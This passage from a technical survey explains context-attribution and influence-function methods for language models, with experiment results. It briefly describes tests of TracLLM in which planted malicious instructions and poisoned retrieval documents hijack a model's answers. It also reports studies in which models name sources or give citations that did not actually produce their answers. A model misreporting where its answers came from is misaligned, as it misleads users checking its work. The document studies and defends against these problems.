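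Together, these techniques made scoring more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. At that speed, mean average precision (a measure of how near the top a ranking places the right items) fell by 10% on HotpotQA. The right items were sentences that human annotators had marked as important, so this is a test of corroborative attribution. Liu and colleagues note that the techniques preserved agreement with the annotators better than agreement with the large model's own leave-one-out scores, so the loss of faithfulness was probably greater than 10%.

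The test contexts were also fairly short, with 38 to 50 sources on average. Liu and colleagues filtered out or truncated the longest ones because they needed exact scores for comparison. The savings should grow with context length, but these experiments don't show how the errors would grow.

### TracLLM: searching for the responsible passages

Even when made faster, leave-one-out gives low scores to passages that could each produce the output alone. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the K passages that contribute most, using Shapley values for groups of passages.

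With 200 passages and K = 5, TracLLM first splits the context into eight groups of 25. It estimates each group's Shapley value from several random orders, keeps the five best groups, cuts each in half and scores the ten new groups. It repeats this until five single passages remain, after six rounds of scoring. With 20 random orders per round, this takes at most about 1,160 passes, compared with 4,000 for estimating every passage's Shapley value directly. For 2,000 passages, it takes about 1,760 passes instead of 40,000, because each doubling of the context adds only one round. The later rounds also take less compute because their prompts are shorter.

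TracLLM improves the search with two adjustments. First, it averages only the largest 20% of a group's marginal contributions, because averaging over all orders dilutes the score of a passage that helps only when another is already present. For example, the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" may depend on one passage comparing Alice with Bob and another comparing Bob with Charlie. Second, it runs the search with two other scores, leave-one-out and the probability of the output given one group alone, and takes the highest result for each passage. The final numbers are useful for ranking, but they are no longer Shapley values and don't predict how large the effect of any removal would be.

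Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM by planting text that made Llama-3.1-8B give a wrong answer. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words, split into 100-word passages. In another, they added five false documents to a search database and gave the model 50 retrieved texts. Each method selected five passages. The table shows the share of selected passages that were malicious and the average time per output.

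| Method | Injected instructions: precision | Seconds | False documents: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley values, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |

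Leave-one-out did badly because four other malicious passages remained after each deletion. In the second row, showing the model one passage at a time worked about as well as TracLLM with around a hundredth of the computation, since each planted text was enough by itself to produce the output. This simpler method does much worse when the output depends on several passages together. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, one planted text named Bob's favourite phrase and another told the model to output it. Scoring passages separately found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

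Wang and colleagues also actually deleted the five passages TracLLM ranked highest. In documents with three injected instructions each, this reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%. This is good evidence that the search finds planted instructions, but ordinary answers seldom depend on text so distinct from its surroundings.

### TokenShapley: a nearest-neighbour stand-in for the model

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes a response to context tokens without altering the prompt. For every token in the context, it stores the token and an embedding (a list of numbers representing meaning) of the words before it. To attribute a token in the response, it embeds the question and the response so far, then finds the most similar stored entries. These neighbours vote on which token should come next. A set of context tokens scores 1 if its vote picks the token the model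 actually wrote, and 0 otherwise.

For this game, an algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values by counting subsets, without sampling. In the experiments, only the single nearest neighbour counted. If the response token is "blue" and the three nearest entries, closest first, end in "blue", "red" and "blue", their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The "red" entry's value is negative because it is used instead of the last "blue" entry whenever the first is absent.

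These scores describe the lookup table, and the language model may behave differently when a passage is removed. If a response word never occurs in the context, every entry also scores zero for it, even if the model derived the word from a paraphrase. The results fit these limitations. On QuoteSum, where people had marked the passage behind each key phrase, TokenShapley chose the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83.9% for a method based on the similarity of the model's internal vectors. But when Xiao and colleagues deleted the sentences that TokenShapley ranked highest in news articles, the log-probability of the summary fell by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 ablations and 0.88 with only 8.

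### Sketching every leave-one-out effect at once

None of these methods comes with a general bound on its error in estimating leave-one-out effects. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) gives such a bound, under an assumption about how smoothly the model responds to deletions.

The method first makes deletion gradual through soft masking. Each token i gets a deletion weight dᵢ between 0 (present) and 1 (deleted). An attention head computes a weighted average over tokens, and soft masking multiplies token i's weight in that average by 1 − dᵢ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Setting dᵢ = 1 in every head of every layer has the same effect as deleting token i while keeping the other tokens' positions unchanged.

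The output f, such as the log-probability of the response, is now a smooth function of the deletion weights. A Taylor expansion around the full prompt gives

f(token i deleted) = f(full prompt) + aᵢ + bᵢᵢ + cᵢᵢᵢ + …

where aᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to dᵢ, bᵢᵢ is half the second derivative, and cᵢᵢᵢ is a sixth of the third. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds aᵢ for all tokens at once. The second-order terms are harder, because they lie on the diagonal of a table b with an entry for every pair of tokens. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, that table has 100 million entries, and the third-order table has a trillion.

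Random directions avoid building these tables. Draw a random number gⱼ for each token, with mean 0 and variance 1, and measure how fast the gradient changes as all the deletion weights move in the direction g. Half of the change in entry i is the sum of bᵢⱼgⱼ over all j. Multiplying it by gᵢ gives

bᵢᵢgᵢ² + (sum over j ≠ i of bᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ)

The first term averages to bᵢᵢ and the second to zero, so the mean over several random directions estimates bᵢᵢ for every token. Further derivatives along the same direction supply the higher orders. (These require complex random numbers, but the idea is the same.)

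The second term is noise, and it is large for tokens that interact strongly with others. The method identifies these tokens from the same samples. It measures f directly after deleting each of the few tokens with the largest estimated errors, and uses the estimates for the rest.

Liaw and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, every estimate has an error of order ε or less after a number of evaluations proportional to

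√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This formula doesn't include the prompt's length. (If the prompt has fewer tokens than the required number of evaluations, the algorithm deletes each token in turn.) The method builds on Gunn's sketch of a training algorithm. Adapting that sketch directly would need on the order of log(n)/ε² evaluations for n tokens, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method that uses only values of f, its gradients and their directional derivatives can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. A method that uses the model's internal structure might do better.

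However, the constants are large. With the settings used in the proof, an error of 1% (relative to the stability constant defined below) at 99% confidence would take more than 110,000 evaluations, so the guarantee doesn't reduce computation on shorter prompts. Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary inference pass because it computes several orders of derivatives. Far fewer evaluations may be enough in practice, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

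The guarantee depends on stability. For every order r, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the order-r table must be at most α/4ʳ, where the constant α doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. This makes high orders small enough to ignore and limits the noise.

A single attention head shows how this can fail. If a token receives a share s of the head's attention, soft masking changes that share to 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − s·dᵢ), and the order-r term of the expansion is −(1 − s)sʳ. For s = 0.1, each term is a tenth of the one before. For s = 0.9, each term is only 10% smaller than the one before. The first derivative then predicts that deleting the token lowers its share from 0.90 to 0.81, and four orders together predict 0.59, but the true value is 0. One dominant passage could cause the same problem for a whole model.

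The experiment avoided that case. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and asked what colour a heated coating turns, which only the seventh passage stated. They assigned each passage a deletion weight. Passage 7 had the largest first derivative, so they measured its effect directly and kept it in the prompt while sketching the other eleven. The estimated totals fell at each order from one to four, as stability requires. Over 128 trials with eight random directions each, the estimates also varied less than those from the older kind of sketch.

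Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that twelve direct deletions might have been faster. The experiment supports stability for one prompt, up to the fourth order, among passages irrelevant to the answer. It doesn't test whether stability holds when an answer draws on several passages. It also doesn't test whether α stays constant as prompts grow, which is what makes the bound attractive for long contexts.

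### Attention weights and input gradients

Attention weights and gradients take about one pass to compute, which makes them practical for long contexts. However, a token with a large attention weight can still have little effect on the answer, because the weight measures only the token's share of a head's average, not what information the head takes from it. In later layers, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so attention to one passage may carry the content of another.

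*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different attention patterns can yield similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation and how one tests it. How well attention predicts the effect of removing a passage seems to depend on the model. In the AttriBoT experiments, attention scored about 10 points higher in mean average precision on Qwen-2.5-72B than on Llama-3.1-70B. AT2's learned weights for each attention head suggest that using attention more selectively may be more reliable. The AttnTrace team says that its attention-based method is over 15 times faster than TracLLM.

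An input gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can misjudge the effect of deleting a whole passage. In the single attention head above, the slope at the full prompt has size s(1 − s), which is 0.09 both for a token with 90% of the attention and for one with 10%, although deleting the first removes nine times as much. The usual gradient norm also ignores the direction of the change, so a passage that makes the answer less likely can score as highly as one that supports it. The derivative with respect to a deletion weight keeps its sign, and in the experiment by Liaw and colleagues it was enough to identify the one passage that mattered.

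Integrated Gradients, an older method, sums gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its scores should add up to the difference in output between the two inputs. But all the tokens change together along the path, so a token's score reflects its part in that joint change and may not equal its leave-one-out effect. Nguyen also found a large discrepancy between the sum of the scores and the difference in output in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, when the choice of subnetworks could change along the path. Holding that choice fixed made the discrepancy much smaller.

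To score a token without deleting it, Shilpika and colleagues compare the probability of the response with its average over every token that could have stood in that position. They weight each token by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. This avoids leaving a gap in the sentence, but a word that the surrounding text makes almost certain scores close to zero, even if deleting it would disrupt the answer.

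## Duplicated passages, knowledge in the weights and the model's own source reports

Deleting a passage reveals its importance only if nothing else supplies the same information. When another passage repeats the information, deleting either one changes little, as with the three identical passages in the opening section. The model's weights can also supply the information. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a prompt containing a question about pandas, a Python library, and a page of documentation that answers it. A model that learned the same fact in training will answer correctly without the page, so the page scores close to zero.

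That score accurately reflects the page's causal effect, since deleting the page would change almost nothing. But it is misleading about whether the page supports the output, because a page on an unrelated subject would get the same score.

### Repeated facts in real documents

Ordinary documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long PDFs from the MMLongBench-Doc benchmark. For 19.5% of their test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location the benchmark lists as its source, often in a sentence restating a number from a chart. The AI model Claude did the annotation, and two human reviewers who checked part of it found copies it had missed, so the true rate may be closer to a third.

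Yuan and colleagues then covered parts of the pages and asked the questions again. Every input contained a copy of the fact. The table includes only questions that the model had answered correctly with nothing covered.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the listed source covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
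| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers persisted when the listed source was removed but not when every copy was removed. In those cases, a leave-one-out test would classify the source as unnecessary, although the answer depended on a fact stated in that source. The samples are small, but the effect is large in all four models. Neither test can identify which copy the model used.

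ContextCite splits credit between duplicated passages. With 128 ablations on Qwen3-4B, a listed source with copies elsewhere scored about a third as high as a source whose fact appeared only once, and its average rank was 13.0, compared with 2.7 for the unique source. The copies' scores added up to about the score of one unique source. A user who reads only the top few results could miss every copy.

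One remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a vision-language model search for other passages that state the same fact. Covering those passages lowered the share of surviving answers to between 32% and 38% on three of the models, while covering the annotated copies lowered it to between 20% and 24%. The search found only about 55% of the pages with copies, so the remedy is partial.

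### RISE: scoring only what the rest of the context lacks

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, think that repeated text should score low. They argue that crediting every copy creates a false impression that many independent sources agreed, and makes a malicious instruction look more important each time it recurs. Their method, RISE, divides the context into units such as instructions, retrieved passages and turns of dialogue. It scores each unit by its conditional mutual information with the output:

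Δᵢ = I(unit i; output | all other units)

Δᵢ measures how much unit i reveals about the output to someone who already knows the rest of the context. Dividing Δᵢ by the sum of the Δ values for all units gives the RISE score. Mutual information describes quantities that vary, so estimating it takes many prompts or generation steps.

RISE by design gives two exact duplicates a score of zero each, because each is completely predictable from the other. Leave-one-out has the same blind spot. Sengupta and colleagues state that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. That can't be true of an exact copy, because adding one reduces the original's score to zero.

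The experiments were small. On 20 examples from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, RISE split credit across duplicates less than a method that perturbs the input (0.50 against 0.73, where lower is better), but plain attention split it least, at 0.29. RISE's rankings were the least stable under changes that left the output the same, with a rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.68 for attention and 0.81 for perturbation. Sengupta and colleagues regard this instability as intended, because RISE moves credit away from copies.

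They also tested GPT-2 on 30 prompts with overlapping passages. RISE matched leave-one-out to the last digit on both measures, including the spread of the results, so the two may have been the same computation in that test. These results give no reason to prefer RISE to leave-one-out, which is simpler.

### Effect or evidence

Whether a repeated passage should score zero depends on how the user plans to use the score. A developer who wants to stop a wrong answer needs the causal effect, and a score of zero is useful because it means deleting this passage alone won't help. If several documents contain the same error, the developer needs the effect of deleting them together. A program that shortens prompts by discarding every low-scoring passage also needs group effects, since it could otherwise discard all the copies of a fact.

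A reader who wants to check an answer needs evidence, and any copy of a supporting passage is enough. A removal score is the wrong tool for this because it can be low even for good evidence. Searching for text that supports the statement is more direct.

*MaxShapley* (2025) uses such support to divide credit between sources. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the highest rating in the set, and exact Shapley values are computed from these ratings. If two sources support a point with ratings of 1 and 0.6, they receive 0.7 and 0.3. Two identical sources with ratings of 1 receive 0.5 each. Because the ratings measure only support, a source gets the same credit even if the fact was already in the answering model's weights, but the scores can't show whether that model used the source.

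### The same context before and after training

Knowledge in the weights acts like another copy of a passage, except that a context attribution method can't delete it. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.1 if the model has neither the passage nor the relevant training, and 0.9 if it has either or both. Deleting the passage lowers the probability by 0.8 in a model without that training and by 0 in a model with it. If the passage and the training were treated as two sources, each would have a Shapley value of 0.4.

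Trinh and colleagues made this comparison with real models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts and kept the base versions. On multiple-choice questions given without any context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each comes with six context segments, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts held out of fine-tuning. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance, then joined the chosen six into one document while tracking the source of each. The researchers tested ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM.

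They first measured whether each method finds the segments that the base model needs. The gain is its accuracy with the full context minus its accuracy with none. Two fractions describe the k highest-scoring segments:

utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with the full context − accuracy without the top k) / gain

Utility measures whether the segments are sufficient, and removal impact measures whether they are necessary. The base-model context attribution score (BCS) is the square root of their product. For example, if accuracy is 40% with no context, 60% with all of it, 50% with only the top segment and 55% with everything except that segment, then utility is 0.5, removal impact is 0.25 and BCS is about 0.35.

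The cross-model consistency score (CAC) compares a method's rankings on the base and fine-tuned models. At each depth d, it takes the share of the top d segments that the two rankings have in common, and it gives depths 1, 2, 3 and so on weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with k = 1:

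| Method | Utility | Removal impact | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Consistency ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 on Llama and from 0.34 to 0.56 across all three models. Two random rankings of six segments would score about 0.32 on average, so most of the rankings after fine-tuning had little in common with the corresponding rankings before it.

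TokenShapley's top segment recovered nearly half of the gain by itself, but deleting it reduced the gain by only 6%, which is typical of repeated evidence. The same pattern appeared with all four methods on Qwen3 32B. However, some of the figures look noisy. Deleting TracLLM's top segment reduced Llama's gain by 75%, while deleting the top two reduced it by only 38%.

A causal score should change when a model learns a fact and no longer needs the segment that states it, so a method with perfect consistency would be wrong about at least one of the two models. Trinh and colleagues regard low consistency as a failure because the segment still supports the answer. CAC and APS therefore test whether scores reflect whether a segment supports the answer, which these methods mostly don't try to do. ContextCite did very well on the usual removal tests, with an LDS of 0.97 for Llama on TyDi QA.

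It is also unclear how much of the change comes from knowledge. The study did not include a model fine-tuned on unrelated text, which would show how much any fine-tuning changes the rankings. After fine-tuning, scores fell for the three methods that use the probability of the response, as expected if the model needed the context less. TokenShapley's scores, which come from the model's internal vectors, changed little overall, but its rankings were about as inconsistent as those of the other methods.

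### Can the scores tell context from weights?

Trinh and colleagues also asked whether scores can distinguish segments that add new information from segments that repeat what the weights already contain. They kept only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the base model, answered correctly without context. Each method then had to label every segment "context" if it came from the held-out texts or "weights" if it came from the fine-tuning texts. Guessing gets half of the labels right. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama.

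None of the four methods produces such labels, so the researchers added rules for converting scores into them. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment counts as "context" if it has at least one sixth of the total positive score, which is an equal share. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the cutoff depends on how well the model recovers the response with no context. If the model recovers it fully, a segment must have at least half of the top segment's score to count as "context".

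These cutoffs can limit the result to at most four correct labels out of six. If one segment has nearly all of the score, the rules label it "context" and the other five "weights", but the correct answer is always three of each. The cutoffs don't explain the failure, though. When the researchers varied the threshold on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the AUC stayed near 0.5, so segments from the two collections had much the same scores.

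The choice of questions is a more serious problem. The fine-tuned model could answer all of them without context, so it needed none of the segments from either collection. GPT-4o had also selected the held-out passages for how well they support the correct answer, and they may state the same facts as the fine-tuning texts. The labels record where a text came from, which need not affect how the model uses it. The experiment does show that a low score is not a reliable sign that the model saw the passage in training, but it is weak evidence that the methods fail to measure causal effects.

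### Asking the model where its answer came from

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied what determines a model's reply when a user asks it where its answer came from. The researchers gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a factual question. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

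The researchers edited the model's cache of keys and values for earlier tokens. In one test, the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France, and the model answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's part of the cache, or replaced it with the cache of an irrelevant document, and asked the model for its source. All four models always named the document as the source, as they did without the edit, even though they could quote the replacement document. Inserting a supporting document after the model had answered from memory also didn't change the source it reported.

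In another test, two runs had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but only one had a document that supported it. The researchers copied the cached question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. The reply then matched the run that the cache came from in every case when the documents were single sentences, and in 97.2% to 100% of cases when they were Wikipedia paragraphs. Copying between runs of the same type did not change the reply.

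The reply therefore depends on a trace that the model formed while answering, rather than on rereading the document. The trace also seems connected to the choice of source. The researchers found a direction in the cached values that separates the two kinds of run. In the two smaller models, shifting the values along this direction during answering switched 51% to 71% of answers from the document's version to the remembered one, and 73% to 85% the other way.

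This is better than a guess made afterwards, but the trace may record only that a supporting document was available. The models would have said that Paris is the capital of France without the document, so a removal test would have shown that the answer didn't depend on it. They still named the document as their source when it stated the fact. Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments don't distinguish between a document being available and the model using it. The experiments also used one wording of the source question and kept only runs in which the answer and the reply to that question were as expected, so the results don't show how often such replies are accurate.

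### What a citation is worth

Citations raise the same problem. A model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree, so the citation is correct but not faithful. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that determine whether it adds a citation. They ran the same question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activations between the runs.

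The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question matched one in the document. If the document mentioned Uganda and the question asked for Uganda's capital, the model's representation of "Uganda" in the question carried a signal that favoured a citation. Copying that representation from one run into the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was the same in both. The representation of the answer was not among the most decisive parts, though it might be expected to be if the citation followed from how the model found the answer. Amplifying the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Citing and answering seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model and on these simple questions.

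Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tried to mislead a model into citing the wrong passage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of a sentence into a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

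The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse on RAGTruth.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based datasets. The test supports a narrower claim, that adding a few matching words to a passage can change that many citations. The original citation may still have pointed to the passage the model used. Khan and Bhuyan also raise the objection that, since the altered passage now contains words from the claim, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

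In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven open models decide legal cases and name the authority they relied on. The models named the right one in 67% to 100% of responses. When the researchers kept the facts the same but asked about an unrelated authority, the verdict changed in 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. Some unchanged verdicts may be correct, because two legal provisions can lead to the same result.

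On CaseHOLD, a set of US court excerpts, at most 22% of answers changed when the researchers replaced only the name of the precedent and left the surrounding text alone. If that text already contained what the model needed, the name was redundant, and its small effect is weak evidence that the model didn't use the precedent.

A citation is useful for pointing readers to text they can check, but neither a citation nor a model's statement that it relied on the document is good evidence that the text produced the answer. To test whether it did, one can delete the cited passage and its copies, then measure the answer's probability again. If the probability hardly changes, the model may have learned the answer in training, or a copy may remain.

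### Credit for the model's own words

Methods that score every token the model has read can also credit the wrong text. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict "noir" because they make an adjective likely, but "black" determines which adjective. A user who sees most of the credit on the French words might conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The scores correctly describe how the model predicted the next token, but the user wanted to know how the prompt influenced the translation.

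The mistake can lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. If a summary contains an invented fact and the summary's own earlier words get high scores, the developer might look for a problem in how the model generates text, when a misleading sentence in the source document may be the cause.

One can measure the prompt's influence by leaving the generated words in place but giving credit only to prompt tokens. In the OLMoE experiment described earlier, this changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as their share of the total credit. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and nearly half of the top five tokens were different. Changing the output measure from the token's logit to its log-probability had about as much effect, with a correlation of 0.57.

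ContextCite avoids the fallacy because it scores only parts of the context. It still misses influence that passes through earlier words in the response, as in the example of an age worked out from a birth year. A user can trace such a case in two steps, from the age to the year and then from the year to the passage that states it. CAGE, a 2025 method by Walker and Ewetz that Nguyen discusses, includes the model's earlier output among the sources to account for this influence.

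## Influence functions and approximations of the curvature

Removing a training example requires retraining the model, unlike removing a passage from a prompt. An influence function estimates the effect of the removal without retraining, using derivatives of the trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for small problems, such as fitting a 10-parameter model to 24 data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

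### Deriving the formula

Let θ be the model's parameters, L(z, θ) the loss on example z, and R(θ) the average loss over all n training examples. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise R. The gradient of R is zero at θ*, because otherwise a small step against the gradient would lower R further.

Now add ε times the loss on z to R. Setting ε = 1/n counts z twice, and ε = −1/n removes it. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, to the point where the gradient of the new objective is zero:

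∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R, gives the rate at which the gradient of R changes. Since that gradient starts from zero, it is close to HΔ after a small move. The other term is close to ε∇L(z, θ*), because the difference involves the product of two small numbers, ε and Δ. Therefore

HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ*), which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Setting ε = −1/n gives the shift that results from removing z. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a query q gives the effect on the query:

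change in query loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The influence score is the part after 1/n, the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. A positive score means that removing z raises the query's loss, so z was helpful. Koh and Liang add a minus sign because they report the effect of giving z more weight. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) omits it and points out the difference. The sign also flips if the output is a log-probability instead of a loss, so comparing scores from two sources requires checking both the sign convention and the output used.

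The training gradient measures how sensitive the loss on z is to each parameter, and it is largest for examples the model still predicts badly. The query gradient measures how sensitive the query is to each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts the training gradient into a change in the parameters. This change is very small for parameters that the training data tightly constrain, because the curvature there is high.

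Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 10 and 0.5, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (3, 0) and example B has (0, 1). A plain dot product gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Dividing each component by its curvature gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 2, so the order reverses. Koh and Liang found a similar effect in a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, but many did harm.

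### Removing 10 from the mean of four numbers

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. This is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(z − θ)², so the formula applies. The gradient for a number z is θ − z, which is −6 for z = 10, and the Hessian is 1. The output is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The predicted shift from removing 10 is therefore ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

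The error comes from the small product that the derivation dropped. The number 10 supplies a quarter of the curvature, so removing it reduces the curvature from 1 to ¾, and the true shift is −1.5 divided by ¾, or −2. For any ε, the exact shift is 6ε/(1 + ε), while the influence function uses the tangent at ε = 0, which is 6ε. The two nearly agree when ε is small. If 10 loses one percent of its weight, the prediction is −0.01500 and the true shift is −0.01504.

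Removing several numbers makes the error larger. For 3 and 10 together, the predicted shifts add up to −1.25, but the true shift is −2.5. If we remove k of n numbers, the predicted shift in the mean is (n − k)/n times the true shift. This factor is the same for every group of k numbers, so the predictions still rank these groups correctly.

### The cost of the Hessian and the first tests on neural networks

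A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For 52 billion parameters, the Hessian has 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Koh and Liang avoided building this matrix. They multiplied the inverse Hessian by the query gradient once, then took the dot product of the result with each training gradient. Some algorithms can compute the inverse-Hessian product using only products of the Hessian with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

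One of these algorithms, LiSSA, starts with r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + r − Hr. For a model with a single parameter, where H = 0.5 and v = 1, r takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. If H = 0.01 instead, the correct answer is 100, and after 100 repetitions r has reached only 64. Networks have many directions of low curvature, so LiSSA often needs thousands of repetitions, and it has to start again for each query.

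For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, with 7,840 parameters, the influence function predictions closely matched the results of retraining with each of the 500 most influential images removed one at a time. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predictions and retraining results was 0.86, although training had not converged.

Koh and Liang also used the scores to trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained a model to predict hospital readmissions from 20,000 patients' records, after removing most of the children so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining children's records were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential training record. The model's coefficients didn't expose the problem, because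 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

### What the formula estimates in a large network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the change in the data is small. Large networks violate the first two assumptions, and removing a whole category of data violates the third. A network with more parameters than training examples can have many equally good minima, and a different random start leads to a different one. Developers also stop training early, so the gradient isn't zero. The curvature is zero or negative in some directions, so the inverse Hessian may not exist.

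Researchers have two standard repairs. The Gauss-Newton matrix G replaces the Hessian by treating the model's outputs as linear in its parameters, which removes the negative curvature. Damping then adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.001 has an inverse of about 10 instead of 1,000. The score becomes

∇L(q)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

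Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that these repairs change what the score estimates. They traced the disagreement between the score and retraining to five sources. The formula starts from the current parameters instead of a new random initialization, damping keeps the parameters near their current values, and retraining includes the effects of extra training if the original run stopped early. The other two sources are errors from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse. In every network they tested, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement.

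The damped formula closely approximates the solution to another problem, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It minimises

(average mismatch with the current predictions) − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the current parameters)

where ε is now the weight taken away from z. Retraining shows what model would have resulted if z had never been in the data. The PBRF shows how the existing model would change if it had to fit z less well while keeping its predictions on the training data, and its parameters, close to what they are now.

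The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three versions of the true change in test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
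| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiments removed about 20 examples per network, so correlations between roughly −0.45 and 0.45 could be due to chance. Noise in retraining may also hide the tiny effect of a single example. Still, the contrast with the last column is large, and it helps explain Koh and Liang's better result for a convolutional network, since they retrained from the existing parameters and tested only the most influential examples.

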